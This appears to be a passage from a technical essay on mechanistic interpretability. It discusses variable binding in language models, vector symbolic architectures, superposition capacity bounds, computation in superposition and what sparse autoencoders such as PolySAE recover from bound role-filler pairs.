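In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to find out where such variables come from. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds. Instead, they appeared to rotate the vector at the last position by an amount that depended on the pattern, moving the right word into the subspace used to produce the output.

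Li and Webb then exchanged the average vectors for A and B and counted how often the answer flipped to the other pattern. It almost never flipped in networks trained on 200 examples and always flipped in those trained on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, increasing the number of training patterns from two to ten raised the flip rate from 5 percent to 95 percent. Varied data evidently made it harder for the networks to succeed by memorising facts about particular words.

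They repeated the experiment with a binding task modelled on Feng and Steinhardt's, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is *tall*. Exchanging the estimated tags flipped every answer, both in a transformer and in a plain feed-forward network that receives all the words at once and has no attention. The feed-forward network cannot perform a lookback, at least not in the form Prakash and colleagues describe. The tag-exchange test therefore shows that a network has a variable for the pair, but not how it uses that variable to find the answer.

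### Which parts resemble a vector symbolic architecture

Like the role vectors of a VSA, the tags are largely independent of the items they mark, they transfer to new items and sometimes to new tasks, and a model can add several of them to one vector. The separate subspaces for characters and containers resemble a VSA more closely, because the same number has a different effect in each. This requires a different matrix for each role, as in matrix binding, or an equivalent product.

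Attention can link *Ann* and *pie* without such a product because both tokens carry matching information. It finds one from the other, much as a database joins two rows that share a key. Attention does multiply the pointer by the address, but the result is a single number that measures how well they match. Binding in a VSA instead produces a new vector that contains the pair and can be stored, moved or bound again.

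VSAs and pointer lookups should also fail differently. In a VSA with random role vectors, crosstalk grows with the number of pairs in the vector, and a wrong answer is as likely to come from a distant pair as from a neighbouring one. A pointer lookup keeps the pairs at separate tokens, so its errors depend on how similar the addresses are. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments, models confused neighbouring groups, which fits the pointer account better, although a VSA whose position vectors vary gradually would make similar mistakes.

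Pointer lookup cannot explain every case, because it needs the original tokens. When one vector has to represent a whole sentence, adding tags to it does not preserve which tag belongs to which word, so the model needs an operation closer to multiplication. The successful role edits in GPT-OSS changed information about a word in the vectors of later tokens, which hold information about several words at once. A model may well use both methods, with pointers linking tokens and role-filler structure inside each token's vector.

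The balance could differ in models such as Kimi K3, where most attention layers add the outer products of keys and values into one matrix. Those layers cannot keep a separate address for every token, so similar tags would cause crosstalk in storage as well as confusion in retrieval. The studies of tags and pointers described here all used models without such layers.

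## How engineered superposition differs from the learned kind

The capacity rule for hypervectors assumes random directions and a known number of items in each sum. In learned superposition, training sets the directions and the input determines how many are in use, so the rule needs checking before anyone applies it to a language model.

### A network that learns to overlap its features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to squeeze n features into m numbers and recover them. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". The network computes

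**h** = W**x**, then **x′** = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**)

Each entry of **x** is the strength of one feature, column i of W is the direction for feature i, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. In the training data, each feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were active. When they were always active, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When five equally important features were each active 5 percent of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

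The simplest case of superposition stores two features in one number. With W = (1, −1), that number is h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h means the first feature is active and a negative h means the second is, and the reading is exact as long as only one is active. If both are active at full strength, h is 0 and neither is detected.

### Random and trained directions

Five random directions in a plane would do much worse than the pentagon. On average, the closest two would be 14 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.97, whereas neighbours in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31.

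This advantage shrinks as features outnumber dimensions. For D vectors of length 1 in N dimensions, a standard result called the Welch bound states that the average squared cosine between different vectors is at least

(D − N) / (N(D − 1))

Crosstalk between two unit vectors can be measured by their squared dot product, which averages 1/N for random vectors in N dimensions. The best arrangement halves this average when there are twice as many features as dimensions, but lowers it by only 1 percent when there are a hundred times as many. If a network has far more features than dimensions and they are active independently, training can therefore do little to reduce average crosstalk, which stays close to 1/N.

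Training can still choose which features overlap, and with which sign. Overlap between features that never occur together does no harm, and ReLU removes the interference from negative overlap when only one feature is active. In a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the network preferred pairs of exactly opposite directions over a wide range of activity levels, which fits about 60 features into 30 dimensions. The capacity rule underestimates how many features such arrangements can hold, and overestimates capacity when features with similar directions occur together, as in the bundle of dog breeds. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat geometric figures are partly specific to their toy model.

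### Many features, few of them active

A language model may have millions of features, but only the active ones add to the sum. So in the capacity rule, M counts the active features, and the codebook size D counts all of them.

The rule also needs a larger constant. Someone reading features from a network does not know how many are active, so each match has to pass a fixed threshold instead of beating its competitors. With the threshold at 1/2, the rule becomes

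N ≈ 8M ln(D/δ)

where δ is the chance of any mistake among the D features. For a million features, 20 of them active, and an error of 1 percent, this gives 160 × ln(100 million), or about 2,950 dimensions. If all million were always active, it would give about 147 million.

The number of active features also varies from one input to the next. By this rule, a vector with 4,096 entries can hold 27 active features. If each of the million features is active independently, with an average of 20 at a time, the vector will be overloaded in about 5 percent of cases. To cover 99 percent of cases, the vector must hold 31 active features, which takes about 4,600 entries. The calculation also assumes that every active feature has full strength. A feature at strength 0.3 would usually fall below the threshold.

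Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, describes the same trade-off as a competition between *composition* and *superposition*. A vector of m bits has 2^m possible patterns. Features that can occur in any combination use these up quickly, since n of them need 2^n patterns, so at most m will fit. If only one feature ever occurs at a time, there is room for 2^m. Networks can mix the two strategies when few features are active together. The capacity rule puts numbers on the mixture, here for 1,000 dimensions and an error of 1 percent:

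| Features active at once | Features the vector can distinguish |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 10⁵² |
| 5 | About 700 million |
| 10 | About 2,700 |

### Composition without binding

Olah uses "composition" to mean the addition of independent features, which is bundling in VSA terms. One of his examples, taken from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, has a neuron for each colour and a neuron for each shape. A later neuron that takes a weighted sum of these cannot respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles and white circles, because the vectors for the first pair have the same total as those for the second, as with the red square and blue circle.

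A code with a separate neuron for every coloured shape can select black circles and white triangles, but its representations of a black circle and a black triangle have nothing in common. With binding, the direction **black** ∘ **circle** + **white** ∘ **triangle** picks out the right objects, and all the products come from the same few colour and shape vectors.

The capacity tests showed that bound pairs take up about as much room as single items. Testing every possible pair during readout requires a larger codebook, but going from 50,000 words to a million word-role pairs raises the required dimension by only about 19 percent. Binding therefore offers little capacity advantage over giving each pair its own direction. Its benefits are that a network has fewer vectors to learn and can apply the same rule to new pairs.

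### Filtering without a list

When cleanup in a VSA picks the right item, it removes all the noise. The toy networks instead use a negative bias, which pushes small matches below zero so that ReLU removes them, but the remaining matches keep some of their error.

The toy networks learn their own codebook in Wᵀ, which has a row for every feature. A layer in a large model cannot work this way if it has far fewer neurons than features.

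Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that cleanup is possible without a neuron for each feature. Their "error correction" layer has d neurons and handles up to roughly d^1.5 features. It returns the same features with much less interference if few are active and the interference starts small, at about 1/√d. As weak evidence that real models do something similar, they cite a finding that small changes to the vectors inside GPT-2 small barely affect its output.

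The capacity rule applies to one reading of one vector. Without correction, a network with many layers would accumulate errors even if each vector were within capacity.

### Computing while features overlap

VSA theory mostly concerns how many items a system can store and retrieve, but a network also has to compute new features from old ones. Hänni and colleagues study the test case of computing the AND of every pair among m features. The direct method uses one neuron per pair, with output ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so 1,000 features require 499,500 neurons.

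Their more efficient method connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it responds when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of two particular features, we average the neurons whose subsets contain both. All of these neurons respond if both features are active, but few do otherwise, because few other features are active. One of their theorems shows that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about √m neurons are enough for this, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition. A deep network that alternates such layers with error correction needs about m^(2/3) neurons per layer.

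A VSA does something similar when it binds a bundle to a permuted copy of itself. The result contains the product of every pair of features, which is their AND when the features have values 0 and 1. With s active items there are s² products, so the dimension needed to read them grows with s².

Hänni and colleagues also prove that linear probes can read all the pairwise ANDs from a sufficiently wide layer with *random* weights. A probe can therefore detect a combination of features that the network never learned to compute and does not use.

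Computing a *chosen* set of features takes more neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a network that must compute m′ particular ANDs. There are so many possible sets of ANDs that the weights need at least about m′ log m′ bits to specify one set. A layer with n neurons has n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. For 4,096 neurons that is around 1.4 million, ignoring constant factors. The number of features that n neurons can *store* grows exponentially with n.

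Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit. Trained networks may stay well short of it. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that its toy model of the AND problem falls well short because the experiment restricted the neurons but supplied plenty of weights. The limit does not contradict the √m result, since "all pairs" is a single fixed function with no choice to specify.

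Circular convolution can compute every pairwise product without any stored weights. But if a system has to distinguish the products that matter from the rest, it must store that information in a codebook or in its weights.

### What a sparse autoencoder does with bound pairs

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's vector **h** as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

**ĥ** = **b** + Σᵢ zᵢ **d**ᵢ

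Most of the strengths zᵢ are zero, and each feature has one fixed direction **d**ᵢ. If the network represents *dogs* as subject and *dogs* as object with different products, the dictionary needs a separate feature for each. With R roles and F fillers, it may need R × F features to describe a code built from R + F vectors.

In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) gave an early warning that a sparse autoencoder can find several directions for the same concept. Suppose a network represents an ordered pair as **x** + A**y**, where A is a fixed matrix and **x** and **y** each draw on the same m features. A sparse autoencoder will then find 2m directions, **v**ᵢ and A**v**ᵢ, which they call "echo" features because both stand for the same concept. If the network uses outer products instead, there are up to m² directions. They give the possible example of a language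 model with one feature for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry.

Many of the m² combinations would be too rare to find. If two concepts occur independently, each once in 10,000 tokens, then 500 million tokens contain about 50,000 examples of each but only about five of the combination.

Echo features could also mislead people who edit models. Suppose **v** is the direction for toxicity, and one layer adds A times the previous token's vector to the current token's vector. A probe trained on the harmless last word of a prompt may then detect toxic content through A**v**. Subtracting A**v** would leave **v** in place at toxic words, so the best direction for predicting toxic output may not be the best one for preventing it.

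Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural. They think the matrix scheme resembles what attention layers do, but they see no obvious way to map tensor-based VSAs onto deep learning architectures. They also cite largely negative results from a search for VSA-style binding in CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

### One equation for several methods

Zhang and McCoy derived sparse autoencoders from tensor products. They fitted a role-filler equation to six models' vectors for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". From each fitted equation, they calculated an autoencoder with one feature per role-filler pair and compared it with trained autoencoders. They measured feature quality as the probability that a feature is more active when its pair is present than when it is absent.

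| Sparse autoencoder | Mean R² | Mean feature quality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 0.98 | 89% |
| Trained with labels for the pairs | 0.98 | 99% |
| Calculated from the role-filler equation | 0.96 | 99% |

They also used fitted equations to predict the results of activation patching, which copies a vector from one prompt into another. To make a model answer as if the subject were *linguist* instead of *actor*, they replaced one bound pair with the other. Across layers and token positions in three language models, the effects correlated with those of ordinary patching at 0.9998 or higher.

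Like linear probes, most of these derivations would also work if each pair had its own unrelated vector, because replacing linguist-as-subject with actor-as-subject does not require the two to share a role vector. Predicting unseen pairs is a stronger test, but Zhang and McCoy tried it only in an exploratory experiment.

Their sentences also show that R + F understates the size of a bound code. The 77 occupations, each as subject or object, and the five verbs make 159 pairs, which can be built from 82 filler vectors and three role vectors. But the equation also needs the matrix W. In the patching experiments, fillers had 128 entries and roles had four, so W had 512 columns, more than the 159 directions it replaced. The bound code is smaller only with larger vocabularies. For 50,000 words with 1,000 entries each and 20 roles with 20 entries each, W has 20,000 columns and replaces a million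 directions.

### Adding products to the decoder

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder but let features interact when the decoder rebuilds the vector:

**ĥ** = **b** + A**z** + λ₂ C₂(**p** ∘ **p**) + λ₃ C₃(**p** ∘ **p** ∘ **p**)

Here **p** is a sum of short vectors, one for each active feature, each weighted by that feature's strength, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. The term **p** ∘ **p** is thus a bundle bound to itself, as in MAP, and contains a product for every pair of active features. When **p** has 64 entries, the additions make an autoencoder for GPT-2 small about 3 percent larger.

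In one example, features for *star* and *coffee* interact at the word "Starbucks". An ordinary autoencoder would need a separate feature for the company. Without one, it would represent the company the same way as any text about stars and coffee.

Koromilas and colleagues tested four language models with three kinds of autoencoder. When a classifier could use only one feature, the products raised its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 8 points out of 100. The gains were largest for GPT-2 small and smallest for Gemma 2. A language model rated about 12 percent of 70,000 feature pairs as highly interpretable combinations.

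In the steering experiment, PolySAE directions moved GPT-2 towards the intended concept better than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder for 21 of 27 concepts. But each steering vector was the *sum* of two features' individual directions, so the experiment shows that training with products improves the single features, not that the products themselves control the model.

PolySAE also does not solve the binding problem. If the active features are *dog*, *man*, *subject* and *object*, then **p** ∘ **p** contains both *dog* with *subject* and *dog* with *object*, whether the sentence is "dog bites man" or "man bites dog". The decoder can distinguish the two sentences only if the encoder has already given them different features.

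### The case for purely additive features

Elhage and colleagues argue that directions are the natural way for neural networks to represent information, because most of a network's computation consists of linear maps. A neuron can read a direction in one step, while nonlinear codes generally take several layers to decode.

The reconstruction results support them. PolySAE can set its extra terms to zero, so it should match or beat an ordinary autoencoder if training goes well. Yet its error was lower in only three of the twelve comparisons. When the reconstructions replaced the original vectors in GPT-2 or another model, both kinds of autoencoder preserved the model's predictions about equally well, scoring between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1. If a large part of these vectors were multiplicative structure that sums could not capture, the products should have reduced the error more clearly. For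 the Othello board, too, Lee and colleagues found that plain linear directions worked as well as factored ones for reading and editing.

A large number of features is not a decisive objection either, because a dictionary needs only the pairs that actually occur. Adler and Shavit cite a dictionary with about 12 million interpretable features for Claude 3 Sonnet. A million word-role pairs would fit in a dictionary that size, although roles for nested clauses would multiply the number of pairs again.

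McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a model could represent *cats-as-subject* as a single concept, but consider it unlikely because the model would have to learn so many such concepts. Their more persuasive evidence is that a rule fitted to some pairs predicts the vectors for others. This is compatible with additive features, because a sum of bound pairs is still a sum. The additive account correctly describes how pairs combine, but it leaves out how the vectors for different pairs are related.

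Wattenberg and Viégas suggest searching existing dictionaries for a single linear map that turns many features into their echoes, such as words as subjects into the same words as objects. Finding one would be strong evidence of a common rule. Fitting the map on half the words and testing it on the rest would rule out memorisation.
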